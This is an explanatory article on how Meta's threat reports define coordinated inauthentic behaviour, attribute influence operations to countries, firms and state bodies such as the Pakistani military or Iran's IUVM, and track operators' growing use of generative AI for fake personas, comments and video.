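# How Meta's threat reports name the countries and firms behind AI-assisted influence operations

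## What Meta's threat reports contain and how they have changed

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes groups of accounts whose operators pose as other people to sway public debate. It has reported publicly on these removals since 2017, and since December 2021 mostly in its Adversarial Threat Report series. A typical entry gives the accounts' country of origin, their target audience, the number removed and, in some cases, the company, party or state body behind them. Recent entries also describe how the operators used generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request.

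An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. Meta calls this offence coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). The operators are the people or organisation that run the accounts, and the sponsor is the government, party or client they work for. Meta uses "network" to mean the set of accounts, Pages (public profiles for an organisation or cause) and Groups (discussion forums) that it removes together as one operation.

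### What counts as CIB

Meta, then called Facebook, introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) recounts that the company had considered "coordinated inauthentic activity" but wanted an acronym other than CIA. Facebook first explained the term broadly, as Pages or people joining forces to mislead others about their identity or activities. By 2020 the written rule also required fake accounts to be "central to the operation".

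That requirement was still there in May 2024, when Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) defined CIB as "coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", with fake accounts at the centre. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* of December 2025 changed the wording to "coordinated networks of Meta assets working together to mislead people using false identities", where an asset is any account, Page or Group. Meta kept this wording in the March and August 2026 editions.

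The move from fake accounts to false identities matters when, for example, a freelancer uses a genuine personal account to run a Page that poses as a local newspaper. The Page has a false identity, but no fake account is involved. In the December 2025 edition, Meta described Russian campaigns in Africa that worked much like this, through hired local social media managers, and noted that Russian networks were relying less on strictly fake accounts. Meta said it changed the wording to simplify the policy and to let uninvolved communities stay online when an operation had targeted or co-opted them. It did not cite the Russian networks' shift as a reason.

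The one-sentence definition also no longer includes "public debate" or "strategic goal". Read literally, it would cover a ring of romance scammers working together under false identities. But Meta puts scams in a separate chapter, so readers can't tell from the definition alone what will appear under the CIB heading.

Through all these versions, Meta has said that it judges behaviour and not content, whoever is behind a network and whether they are foreign or domestic. A woman may praise the governing party under her own name, but she breaks the rule if she posts the same comments, word for word, through forty invented citizens. Meta therefore does not have to decide whether the praise is true or fair. There is also a technical argument for this approach. Meta relies on patterns in how accounts act and interact, which it calls behavioural signals, and these do not depend on what the accounts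 post, so better writing by a person or a machine does not remove them.

Meta still has to judge which behaviour is deceptive enough to count as coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) rather than the lesser offence of inauthentic behavior. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020), then Facebook's head of security policy, acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct. Franklin and colleagues distinguish the two offences by identity: CIB operators build false personas, while the lesser offence mostly consists of inflating the reach of posts, with little effort to hide from Meta. The classification affects how much detail Meta publishes. Meta gave only a few lines of joint summary to the "simpler inauthentic clusters" it removed in France, Germany, Poland and Italy before the 2024 European elections, but a full entry to a Croatian network it classed as CIB.

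### From single posts to a twice-yearly report

Meta's list of its disclosures begins in September 2017, with a post about Russian activity around the 2016 US election. The post, published while members of Congress were pressing the company for answers, gave a count of accounts and a figure for advertising. From 2018 the company announced each takedown or batch of takedowns separately, and in March 2020 it switched to monthly reports.

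The first Adversarial Threat Report followed in December 2021, shortly after the company took the name Meta. Quarterly editions ran from April 2022 to May 2025. The next was due that August, but Meta instead added a notice to its list of reports, in a version dated 27 August 2025, saying that it was changing the format and would publish again the next quarter. The new report came out in December and covered two quarters. In it, Meta announced that it would publish twice a year.

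Meta's threat reports once covered only coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), but they now cover more subjects. The December 2025 edition has chapters on fraud, AI and CIB. In March 2026 Meta added drug cartels and "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The August 2026 edition covers scams, CIB, the security of AI systems, terrorist organisations and companies that sell surveillance tools. CIB takes up 14 of that edition's more than fifty pages.

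The labels on the two latest editions can mislead readers about the period covered. Meta published the "First Half 2026" edition on 11 March, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and its CIB chapter covers networks removed in the last quarter of 2025. The "Second Half" edition came out on 27 August, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), and mainly covers January to June. A timeline based on the periods covered would be more accurate than one based on the labels.

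### One entry, field by field

The May 2024 edition describes a small Croatian network whose operators created fictitious people, ran Pages and tried to attract an audience. When that failed, they turned to commenting on Croatian news and political Pages, where they praised the governing party, the Croatian Democratic Union (HDZ), and criticised its opponents. One persona claimed a military background and posted memes depicting right-wing candidates as puppets of Viktor Orbán and Vladimir Putin. Another posed as an environmentalist who distrusted the media, disliked the mayor of Zagreb and favoured HDZ. The fake accounts befriended one another and liked one another's comments. Some had AI-generated profile photos.

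| Field | What Franklin and colleagues reported | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets removed | 104 Facebook accounts, 39 Pages, 7 Instagram accounts | The size of the apparatus; the number of people running it could be far smaller |
| Origin and target | Croatia; audiences in Croatia | A place, which need not identify a sponsor |
| Followers | About 100 accounts for the Pages, about 150 for the Instagram accounts | Accounts that followed at least one of them |
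| Ad spending | About $20, in US dollars | Spending on Facebook ads only, not the cost of the operation |
| How Meta found it | Public reporting by Gong, a Croatian NGO | An outside lead, which Meta then investigated |
| Who Meta linked to it | Individuals associated with HDZ's youth organisation | No named person, and no finding that the party gave an order |

The ad spending is easy to miss because Meta reported it only in an appendix, twenty pages after the main entry.

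Follower counts need the most care. A Bangladeshi network in the same edition had 50 Facebook accounts, fewer than half as many as the Croatian one, yet about 3.4 million accounts followed its Pages, so the number of assets is a poor guide to audience size. Follower counts can also miss part of the audience. By the end, the Croatian operators were working mainly in the comment sections of other people's Pages, where people could read their comments without following the network. Meta reported that the comments "rarely received authentic engagement" but did not say how many people saw them.

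The field on discovery affects every other entry, since a network that nobody reports and no investigator looks for has no entry at all. Some leads come from parties with an interest in the result. François and douek cite a case in which the French government sent Facebook evidence of Russian campaigns in Africa while a network run by people associated with the French military was also operating there. Facebook eventually removed and disclosed the French network as well.

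### The totals by country

Meta also keeps a running count of networks by the country from which people ran them. In December 2024, it had counted 39 from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China, according to figures quoted by Social Media Today. By August 2026, those counts had risen to 53, 41 and 14. Since 2017, Meta has traced networks to 81 countries and found that they targeted at least 135, most often the United States, followed by Ukraine and France.

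These figures are minimum counts. Meta has found at least 53 networks that it places in Russia, and the order of the top three did not change between the two dates. It is hard to conclude much more from the figures because each network counts once, regardless of size. A Russian network with six Facebook accounts and four Pages, aimed at Hungary's 2026 election, counts as much as an Iranian one with 294 Instagram accounts. The country totals also leave out networks of unknown origin, such as one in the May 2024 edition that had 1,326 Facebook accounts and about $42,000 in ad spending and was aimed at Moldova and Madagascar.

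A rise from 39 to 53 might mean that Russian operators became busier, or equally that Meta got better at catching them or assigned more investigators to Russia. It is impossible to tell which from the figures, because nobody knows how many networks went undetected. François and douek make the same point about platform disclosures in general, and cite reporting that geography and public relations influence which campaigns platforms pursue.

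The totals also do not show how many governments were responsible for the networks. One network in the August 2026 edition appears under France and Spain, although Meta found links to freelancers who were probably working for Russian individuals. Another appears under Ukraine and Bulgaria and is traced to a Ukrainian expatriate, and its entry mentions no government. Meta has separate rules for deciding when to name a sponsor.

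### What outsiders can check

Meta publishes threat indicators on the code-sharing site GitHub. These are traces of an operation, such as web domains and accounts on other services. Meta sorts them by the Online Operations Kill Chain, which lists the steps operators go through, from acquiring accounts to replacing those they lose. Researchers can search for a listed domain on Telegram or X. The amount of material varies widely between networks. The appendix to the May 2024 edition lists 16 domains for the Bangladeshi network, along with accounts on X, Telegram, YouTube and TikTok. For the Croatian network it gives no domains or account names, only counts and descriptions such as "Posing as environmentalist". Franklin and colleagues warn that an account that shares an operation's links is not necessarily part of it, because ordinary users share them too.

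When Meta removes a network, the network's posts disappear from public view. Copies of what had been public go into Meta's Influence Operations Research Archive, where researchers Meta has vetted can study what the network posted and how it presented itself. Meta says the archive holds previously public content, so it would not include the private technical records that may connect an account to a person or an office.

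Findings by other investigators are the best check on Meta's own, particularly when they draw on different data. In August 2026 Meta described a Russian campaign that hid its opinion surveys behind an invented research institute, which GLOBSEC, a think tank based in Slovakia, had already exposed. In the same report, Meta credited OpenAI with the information that led it to a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. In March 2026 Meta reported that it had also passed findings on a Russian network to OpenAI, which did its own investigation and removed the network from its services. Meta can see accounts and advertising, while OpenAI can see how people use its models, so agreement between them is good evidence, though weaker than it would be if neither had tipped off the other.

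François and douek doubt that these reports form a full record. They write that platform reports are "simply records of the campaigns these platforms chose to investigate and disclose". A company that classes a network as CIB is expected to describe it publicly, but if it calls the same accounts spam, they are counted only as part of a large total. The company therefore has a reason to use the CIB label sparingly when it wants to avoid attention and generously when it wants to look vigilant. Their example is Spamouflage, a pro-China operation that flooded several platforms with low-quality posts. By October 2021, Google had reported on it and Twitter had released data, but it had not appeared in Facebook's CIB reports, and Facebook had not explained why.

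In March 2026 Meta wrote that it aims to report comprehensively on the CIB networks it disrupts, while covering only a selection of the other harms in the report. Facebook's monthly reports made a similar promise, and François and douek objected at the time that nobody outside the company could verify it, an objection that still holds. Meta has also reduced outside access by ending research partnerships and closing CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. *The Need to Make Content Moderation Transparent*, written by researchers for Tech Policy Press, put outside visibility into Meta's moderation at "near zero" after those changes. That may be fair for moderation as a whole, but it is too strong for CIB, given the indicators and the archive.

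Meta withholds detail mainly because operators read the reports too. Discussing Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, Franklin and colleagues leave out details that "may tip off malicious groups on how to evade detection". This is a serious reason while a detection method is in use, and operators do adapt. Those in Croatia changed names and profile pictures after Gong published. The reason is less persuasive for a network that disappeared years ago and has not come back. Platforms also cite privacy, which François and douek accept as a valid concern, though a weaker one where the accounts belong to invented people. Twitter disclosed more than Facebook in this period through a public archive of posts and accounts, but it limited the archive to operations it could reliably tie to a state.

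Gong had accused HDZ of using bots before Meta reported on the Croatian case. Meta's finding was narrower, about people associated with the youth organisation, and Meta published no evidence for that link that readers could examine.

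## How Meta decides whether to name a country, a government or nobody

Meta linked the Croatian network only to "individuals associated with" the party's youth organisation. That caution is consistent with rules the company published in 2018. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, explained in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* (2018) when the company would publicly attribute an operation, meaning say who was responsible for it.

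Stamos described how investigators try to find the operator and then tie the operator to a sponsor. Finding the operator takes more than looking up who owns the internet address behind a fake account, because operators often use commercial servers or innocent people's hacked computers.

### The evidence Facebook would use

Stamos sorted the evidence into four kinds: political motive, coordination, techniques and technical forensics.

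An investigator can argue from political motive by comparing an operation's apparent aims with a government's known goals. Stamos thought Facebook should not comment publicly on governments' motives because it lacked the intercepted communications, human sources and analysts that intelligence agencies have. The company kept to this in August 2021, when it attributed a smear campaign against the Pfizer and AstraZeneca vaccines to a firm called Fazze. Russia was marketing its own vaccine abroad at the time. Facebook said that Fazze had worked mainly from Russia for an unknown client, and did not speculate about the motive (Fortune, 2021).

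Coordination between two groups can help show who is behind an operation, but only if they share something secret, such as unpublished stolen data. Public interaction between them may be coincidence. The techniques a group habitually uses can suggest a known operator, but Facebook would not rely on them alone. It relied most on technical forensics, the digital traces an operation leaves behind. If Facebook had high confidence in this evidence, it would name someone, especially if a partner had independently reached a compatible result.

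When investigators suspect a government, they also have to judge how closely it was involved. Stamos used a ten-step scale for this, borrowed from the security scholar Jason Healey. It runs from "state-prohibited", where a government actively stops attacks from its territory, to "state-integrated", where the attackers are fully part of the state. Facebook put the theft and leaking of emails during the 2016 US election at the integrated end. Its own investigation and information from the US government had both linked the operation to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

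Facebook was highly confident that the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation, ran the fake accounts used to sow division around the same election. The Russian government's role was harder to determine. Stamos only summarised the public debate, in which most people seemed to settle between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered". That range is wide, since a government that encourages an operation may do no more than express support for it.

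### The 32 Pages

On the day Stamos published the rules, Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts without saying who ran them. A known IRA account had been an administrator of one of the Pages, but Stamos didn't think this was enough to blame the IRA, because genuine political groups had also interacted with IRA content. The operators' techniques resembled the IRA's, but Facebook and others had described those techniques publicly, so anyone could have copied them. The forensic evidence was too weak for high confidence, and these operators hid their identities better than the IRA had in 2016. They might have been the IRA using better methods, or a different group. Facebook gave its technical findings to US law enforcement, which had more information and might later be able to name someone.

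Facebook could still remove the Pages, because its rule applies no matter who is behind a network. Investigators have to show that the identities are false and that the accounts work together, but they can wait until later to work out who is behind them.

The timing of a removal also affects how much Meta knows about who is behind a network. In a companion post to Stamos's, Facebook's director of security, Chad Greene, wrote that the company prefers to watch a network until it is no longer learning much. It moved faster against the 32 Pages because an event was approaching, and a longer investigation might have produced a name. Sometimes Meta names those responsible after the removal. It reported the Doppelganger network in September 2022 and linked two Russian companies to it that December (Meta, 2022).

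### From "unknown origin" to a state body

Meta's later reports range from no attribution at all to naming a branch of an army.

| How far Meta went | Target of the network | Meta's wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Moldova and Madagascar | "Unknown origin" | Franklin and colleagues, May 2024 |
| A country | Taiwan | "originated from China" | Meta, March 2026 |
| Individuals in a country | Azerbaijan | "Azerbaijani individuals located in Iran and Germany" | Meta, March 2026 |
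| People tied to a party | Bangladesh | "individuals associated with the Awami League party" | Franklin and colleagues, May 2024 |
| A company | About 20 countries | "with high confidence to Ruposters", a Moscow news aggregator | Meta, March 2026 |
| A state body | Pakistan | "attributed to the Pakistani military's" public relations wing | Meta, March 2026 |

Meta gave the origin of the Moldova and Madagascar network as unknown. Its operators used browser anonymisers and sent their traffic through Lithuania and Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. Their mistakes showed Franklin and colleagues that several clusters of accounts belonged together, but not where the operators were. In Moldova the network criticised the government and its moves towards the EU, and posted about Ilan Shor, a politician under sanctions. Many readers would suspect Russia from this content, but under the 2018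 rules that is not enough to name it.

Meta concluded that the Taiwan network came from China but named no person, company or state body there. The operators disguised their location by routing traffic through proxy servers in Taiwan, and they wrote in traditional Chinese script. They gave their Pages names such as Taiwan Gossip Net, claimed that Taiwanese volunteers ran them, and invited readers to send in anonymous grievances. The Pages promoted Beijing's views and criticised Taiwan's ruling party, and about 93,000 accounts followed them.

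"Originated in" means only that people ran the accounts from the named country. Those people could be civil servants, contractors or enthusiasts, and their client could be in another country. "Links to individuals in" a country means that Meta has connected the network to particular people there. Meta usually doesn't say who they are, what the link consists of or whether anyone pays them. Its wording leaves open whether the Azerbaijanis in Iran and Germany were working for Tehran or acting on their own convictions.

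In the August 2026 edition, Meta attributed a Russian network to "Russian individuals" but gave a stronger hint by adding that some of them had earlier been suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, which closed in 2023. Meta didn't say who had suspected them, and it didn't attribute the network to any organisation.

Meta now writes more freely about motive than Stamos thought it should. In March 2026 it wrote that the network run by Azerbaijanis "aimed to destabilize Azerbaijan politically" and to promote Iranian regional interests. Few readers will notice that this is a claim about the network's aims rather than Tehran's.

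### Tracing Endless Mayfly

Meta gave an unusually full account of its evidence in December 2025, when it attributed a long-running Iranian operation to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), a propaganda group. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had named the operation Endless Mayfly. The operators had been active since 2013, mostly posing as news outlets and civil society groups. Facebook removed their Liberty Front Press network in 2018, in its first takedown of an Iranian operation. Microsoft and OpenAI later reported on websites aimed at the 2024 US election, and Meta sought to show that the same operation ran both the network and the websites.

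The operation had long relied on a small Iranian hosting company and a limited range of internet addresses. In early 2024 many of its websites moved to new addresses, apparently to evade investigators, but they moved at the same time, which suggested that they had a common manager.

The newer websites, built with the common publishing program WordPress, also had the same add-ons, similar page footers and recycled analytics tags. An analytics tag is code that reports a site's visitors to its owner's account, so when two sites share a tag, the same person or team often manages both. Public searches showed that this combination of features was extremely rare. They also led Meta to an Iranian web designer who had run a core cluster of accounts in the 2018 network. Meta found a technical connection between that designer and the websites aimed at the US election.

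This is good evidence of continuity between 2018 and 2024, because an imitator could copy a website's layout but would be unlikely to share its designer. The evidence that IUVM was responsible is thinner. Meta wrote that several lines of internal and public evidence supported the attribution, but didn't explain how the designer or the websites connect to the group. The link to the Iranian state rests on US sanctions, with Meta citing in a footnote the US government's finding that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, owns or controls IUVM. Meta also noted that the content matched Iran's foreign policy and that the websites often appeared in state-owned media, which is consistent with state control but doesn't establish it.

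### When hired locals run the accounts

Investigators could follow Endless Mayfly's traces because it built and ran its own websites. In the African campaigns that Meta described in the same edition, the traces on Facebook led to local social media managers, many of whom used their own accounts.

One of these campaigns used 67 Facebook accounts, 70 Pages and two Groups, and spent about $107,300 on ads. About 621,400 accounts followed the Pages. Some of the freelancers advertised on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Meta believed they didn't know who the sponsor was. They operated independently but ran the same or nearly the same ads, often within two days of one another. They also disguised sensitive words the same way, writing "fr@nce" and "4ng0la". Meta inferred that they were probably getting instructions outside its platform, and described them as "likely working on behalf of individuals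 in Russia".

The matching ads are good evidence of a common client, but they don't show that the client was Russian. The ads promoted Russian interests, and Meta said its analysis had benefited from reporting by VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference. VIGINUM may well be right, but France has an interest in the result because the ads attacked its partnerships with African countries. Meta did not explain what else led it to link the client to Russia.

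In a smaller case, a freelancer in Cameroon ran two supposedly independent news brands, which at times posted videos featuring employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, without disclosing their employer. Meta could therefore identify the client more specifically, as RT employees, but it still wrote "likely". It thought this freelancer might have known who the sponsor was. Hiring locals also makes removals less disruptive for a sponsor, because it can quickly replace anyone who loses an account.

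### Does Meta name every government alike?

Meta says it publishes its reports mainly to improve the shared understanding of threats and to hold the people behind them accountable. Names matter most for accountability. Another platform can block a web domain without knowing who registered it, but nobody can be held accountable for a network of unknown origin. If accountability is the aim, Meta should be as ready to expose the United States, or a government that could jail its staff, as it is to expose Russia or Iran.

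Meta has exposed people linked to the US military. Its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* of November 2022 covers a network of 39 Facebook accounts, 16 Pages, two Groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The operators posed as locals in countries including Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq and Kazakhstan. They praised the US military, criticised Iran, China and Russia, and posted mainly during US east coast business hours. Meta wrote that it had found "links to individuals associated with the US military". It later used almost the same wording for the Croatian and Bangladeshi parties.

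The Pentagon had already faced questions about such accounts in September 2022, when its spokesman Pat Ryder confirmed a review of psychological warfare operations but would neither confirm nor deny that the military had run the accounts (Malay Mail, 2022).

Facebook had known about military accounts for at least two years by then. According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), Facebook executives went to the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 and warned that their staff had easily identified the military's fake accounts, which broke Facebook's rules. The military replied that many of the accounts were for counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave the content up. It also promised to stop spreading Covid-19 propaganda, and some of the accounts stayed active.

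*The Washington Post* also reported that year that David Agranovich, Facebook's director for global threat disruption, had warned a Pentagon official that if Facebook could find the accounts, adversaries could too. People familiar with the conversation summed up his point as "Guys, you got caught," according to TweakTown's *US Military caught spreading propaganda by Facebook and Twitter*, which relays the *Post*'s report.

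The vaccine campaign continued into 2021, and its operators told Muslims in Central Asia that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Facebook then took its complaint to President Biden's National Security Council, which ordered the military that spring to stop all anti-vaccine messaging. Reuters based its account of these exchanges on unnamed sources, but a senior defence official acknowledged the secret propaganda against China's vaccine. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the military used social media to counter "malign influence attacks" on the US and its allies.

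The US military therefore got a private warning long before Meta publicly linked anyone to it. Meta mentions no comparable approach to Tehran in its account of Endless Mayfly. One argument for the private route is that Facebook's complaint seems to have helped end the anti-vaccine messaging. But in the meantime, readers of the posts had no way of knowing who had written them.

An Indian case is more damaging to Meta's claim of even-handedness. In September 2023 Joseph Menn and Gerry Shih (2023) reported in *The Washington Post* that Facebook had traced hundreds of fake accounts to the Indian army's Chinar Corps, which is based in Kashmir. The accounts praised the army's crackdown there and accused Kashmiri journalists of sedition. Executives in Facebook's Delhi office objected to removing the network, warning against antagonising a government over its actions in territory it controlled. They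 also feared imprisonment for treason. The network stayed up for another year, until top executives intervened.

The Wire, summarising the *Post*'s investigation, adds that location data from some accounts led to a Chinar Corps building in Srinagar. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, decided to remove the network after consulting the company's top lawyers, but Meta did not disclose the removal. The Delhi staff had some reason to be afraid, because police had raided Twitter's offices in India in May 2021, though the authorities never took legal action against the staff. Researchers at Stanford had studied a similar network on Twitter and declined to name an operator because they lacked the evidence, which Meta had but did not publish. Meta spokeswoman Margarita Franklin told the *Post* that the company prohibits coordinated inauthentic behavior and that "we enforce these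 policies globally", but her reply, reproduced by Entireweb, doesn't address the decision not to publish.

A more recent Indian entry also gives little detail. In December 2025 Meta reported a domestic network with 59 Facebook and 152 Instagram accounts, but did not say who was behind it or which political side it supported. In the entry just before it, Meta attributed a domestic network in Poland to an individual based there and reported that its content favoured the Law and Justice party. Meta may have had less evidence about who ran the Indian network, but it would have been able to read the posts to see which side they supported.

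### Tips from governments

Governments also supply leads. In a November 2018 post that appears alongside Stamos's, Gleicher wrote that law enforcement agencies can find connections outside Facebook, so their tips can help the company attribute an operation. Facebook vets the source of a tip, weighs the tip against its own investigation, and refuses government requests it considers too broad. In March 2026 Meta repeated that it investigates outside leads independently, which is a sensible safeguard when the source has an interest in the result.

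Gleicher's list of partners included the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which US Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded in February 2025. Meta says it still works with law enforcement when appropriate. But Meta drew on US government findings in both the GRU and IUVM cases, so if American agencies investigate foreign influence less, it may more often be able to name only a country or a few individuals.

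In November 2026, before local elections on the 28th, Taiwanese officials flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta as part of a suspected Chinese campaign. *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes their evidence. Of 2,400 accounts in one government report, 74% listed China as their location, around 25% listed none and 1% listed Russia. The accounts fell into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers, which suggested that someone had created them in batches. The report put the operators "in China or Russia", which is less definite than the officials' description of a Chinese campaign.

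Meta removed the accounts, many of which its systems had already disabled. A spokesperson called them "low-quality fake accounts" and said that none had posted about election-related topics and most had no followers. In The Jerusalem Post, a Taiwanese official instead described accounts that began with everyday subjects such as fortune-telling and went on to attack candidates. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile now that the profiles are gone. In the statement Reuters quoted, Meta did not blame China or anyone else.

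## What the reports say about AI use by networks from China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere

Meta can often spot AI use without knowing who is behind a network. It could not trace the operators who targeted Moldova and Madagascar to any country, but it recognised some of their profile photos as images made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), an early type of image generator. Meta had been finding such faces on fake accounts since 2019. In May 2024, Franklin and colleagues reviewed AI use and listed only a few other examples, none of which had made a network harder to remove.

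### The 2024 baseline

The Chinese network that Franklin and colleagues described targeted Sikhs in India, Canada, Australia and elsewhere. The operators posed as Sikhs and invented an activist movement, Operation K, which called for protests in New Zealand and Australia. Franklin and colleagues wrote in their summary that the movement's posters were "likely" AI-made, but in the full entry they said only that the network's images came from either AI or photo-editing tools. The network had 37 Facebook accounts and 13 Pages, and about 2,700 accounts followed the Pages.

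An Iranian network in the same edition targeted Israel with 22 Facebook and 23 Instagram accounts. Some of its personas were right-wing Israelis who backed Benjamin Netanyahu, and others were young liberal women who posted about anti-government protests. They wrote mostly in Hebrew, and other users sometimes called them fake. Franklin and colleagues reported no AI use by this network. The operators may still have used a chatbot to draft or translate posts, since short texts may not show any sign of it.

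By August 2024, Meta had also reported on a Russian network that ran invented news sites such as Euro Top News, which claimed to be British. Franklin and colleagues thought the operators had probably used AI to summarise articles from Fox News, Deutsche Welle and other outlets, so that the copies would look original. The operators also posted videos of AI-generated newsreaders on YouTube.

Doppelganger, the long-running Russian operation, used AI for posts, translation and images. Franklin and colleagues examined the images directly but relied on outside reports for the posts and translation, including one by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The operators tried several times to run a French ad about wine and stress, each time with a different, probably AI-made picture of a wine glass. They apparently changed the picture because Meta's automated systems can recognise one they have already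 blocked. Many of the images had obvious defects, and Meta blocked the wine ad before anyone saw it. Franklin and colleagues concluded that AI had given operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains".

Clegg (2024) repeated that judgement in December in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, adding that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during that year's major elections. The ratings came from Meta's outside fact-checking partners, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024).

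The 1% is therefore a share of what fact-checkers rated as misinformation, not of all political posts or of posts by influence operations. When a fake account posing as an Israeli student gives an opinion about Netanyahu, it makes no factual claim, so the post would not count even if AI had written it. The figure is decent evidence that deepfakes weren't widespread in the 2024 elections, but it is nearly useless for measuring AI use by covert networks.

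### From testing to routine use

In December 2025 Meta wrote that AI use by influence operations had once been rare and ad hoc, but that many of the networks it removed were now "at least testing" AI. The operators of the Indian network in the same report used AI for profile pictures, biographies, images, captions and comments. Meta noted that operators no longer needed cartoonists, designers, writers and translators, but it had not seen this lead to greater success.

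The network that Meta attributed to the Pakistani military's public relations wing in March 2026 used AI even more widely. The operators posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province with a long-running separatist insurgency, and praised Pakistan's central government. They used AI tools to identify potential targets, language models to write in English and Urdu, and video generators to make photorealistic "journalists", who appeared in interviews on the network's Pages. They stole photos of real people in regional dress for profile pictures, though. The network had 23 Facebook accounts, eight Pages and 14 Instagram accounts, and about 64,000 accounts followed the Pages.

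Meta did not explain how it knew that the operators had used AI to find targets, a use that would leave little trace on Facebook. Its investigation began with information from an unnamed "industry peer". If that peer was an AI developer, it may have seen the operators' requests.

In August 2026 Meta went further and wrote that it could identify some use of generative AI by every network described in that edition. The individual entries do not fully support this. The table covers the nine numbered case studies and three networks that Meta linked to the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog, two of the organisations behind Doppelganger.

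| Origin | Target | AI use described in the entry or the AI chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (Social Design Agency) | The EU and Ukraine | None |
| Russia (ANO Dialog) | Armenia and its diaspora | Personas and videos |
| Russia (ANO Dialog) | Moldova, the US, Ukraine, African countries | None |
| France and Spain | France and seven African countries | None |
| Israel | Eight countries | Automated comments |
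| Iran | Five African countries | Graphics |
| Russia | Hungary | Content for fake news sites |
| Russia (Burke Institute) | Western countries, mainly France | Photos, videos and supporting material |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | European countries and the US | News articles |
| Russia | Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East, Africa | None |
| Iran | Azerbaijan, and to a lesser extent Georgia and Armenia | Images and video characters |
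| Iran | The US | Some of the content |

Meta described AI use in eight of the twelve networks. It may have found AI in the other four and left it out, perhaps because the only example was a profile photo. But readers cannot check the claim that "every" network used AI. Even eight of twelve is a large change from May 2024.

### Three trends in the August 2026 report

Influence operations first used AI to make fake profile photos. They now also use it to create what Meta calls a "full-stack synthetic persona", an invented person whose photos, videos, biography and supporting material are all AI-generated. Meta's example is a Russian network built around a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel. The institute published a "Burke Sovereignty Index" that supposedly measured how independent each country was. The operators cited it to argue that certain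 countries were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the EU.

On Instagram, the institute's invented analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees spoke to the camera in short videos, and their faces matched their profile photos. The videos, photos and biographies made one another more believable, because someone who wondered whether an analyst was real could find more pictures and a biography.

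However, much of the institute's academic work needed no AI. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online. Besides using AI-made people, the operators listed real experts as affiliates without asking them. At least three were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and none of the three had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

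They gained almost no audience on Meta's platforms, despite spending about $6,400 on ads. About 200 accounts followed the Pages, and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts. Some associated Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

The second trend Meta describes is automation. An influence-for-hire operation in Israel connected its software to an AI service that wrote comments to suit each post. The comments that the firm STOIC had probably generated with AI in 2024 were often unrelated to the posts they answered. Once such a system is running, an operator can produce many more comments with little extra work. Varied comments are also harder to spot than copied ones. In the network from Ukraine and Bulgaria, one cluster of accounts posted identical messages in quick succession, which Meta took as a sign that a script was running them.

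The third trend is video. ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government, ran a network of 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages and 13 Instagram accounts before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026. The network promoted the Strong Armenia party and the Russian-Armenian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan in Armenia and among Armenians in Germany, France and the US. One persona was "Ani", a 25-year-old with ties to Berlin and Yerevan who promised honest opinions about Armenia.

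Meta was struck that the people in the network's AI-generated videos matched their AI-generated profile photos. Keeping an invented face consistent from one clip to the next used to take a lot of manual work. Meta found AI video in networks linked to Russia and Iran and in networks run by commercial firms, so AI video is no longer limited to a few well-funded operators.

### How Meta can tell

Meta rarely explains how it identified a particular image or text as AI-made. For Doppelganger's images, it pointed to visible defects. In August 2026, it wrote that forensic analysis could still distinguish AI video from real footage in most of the cases it had reviewed.

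AI-generated text is harder to identify. In the Pakistani case, Meta described comments in "clean, consistent prose", but skilled human writers also write that way. The best evidence for text comes from the company whose model produced it. When Meta reported in February 2025 that AI had written a Ghanaian network's comments, it cited OpenAI. It relied on its own judgement for the same network's profile photos and wrote only that they were "likely" AI-generated.

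Meta's earlier reports often described AI use as "likely", including in the Operation K posters, STOIC's comments, Euro Top News's summaries and Doppelganger's pictures. In March 2026 Meta stated plainly that the Pakistani operators had used language models and generated video, but it called the text of their Facebook and Instagram posts "likely AI-generated". By August 2026 the word had almost disappeared from descriptions of AI use, though Meta still applied it to "Ani" in a caption. Meta may have better evidence now, or it may have come to expect AI and stopped hedging. It hasn't said which, so the increase in reported AI use may not be a precise measure of the increase in actual use.

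### Leads to and from OpenAI

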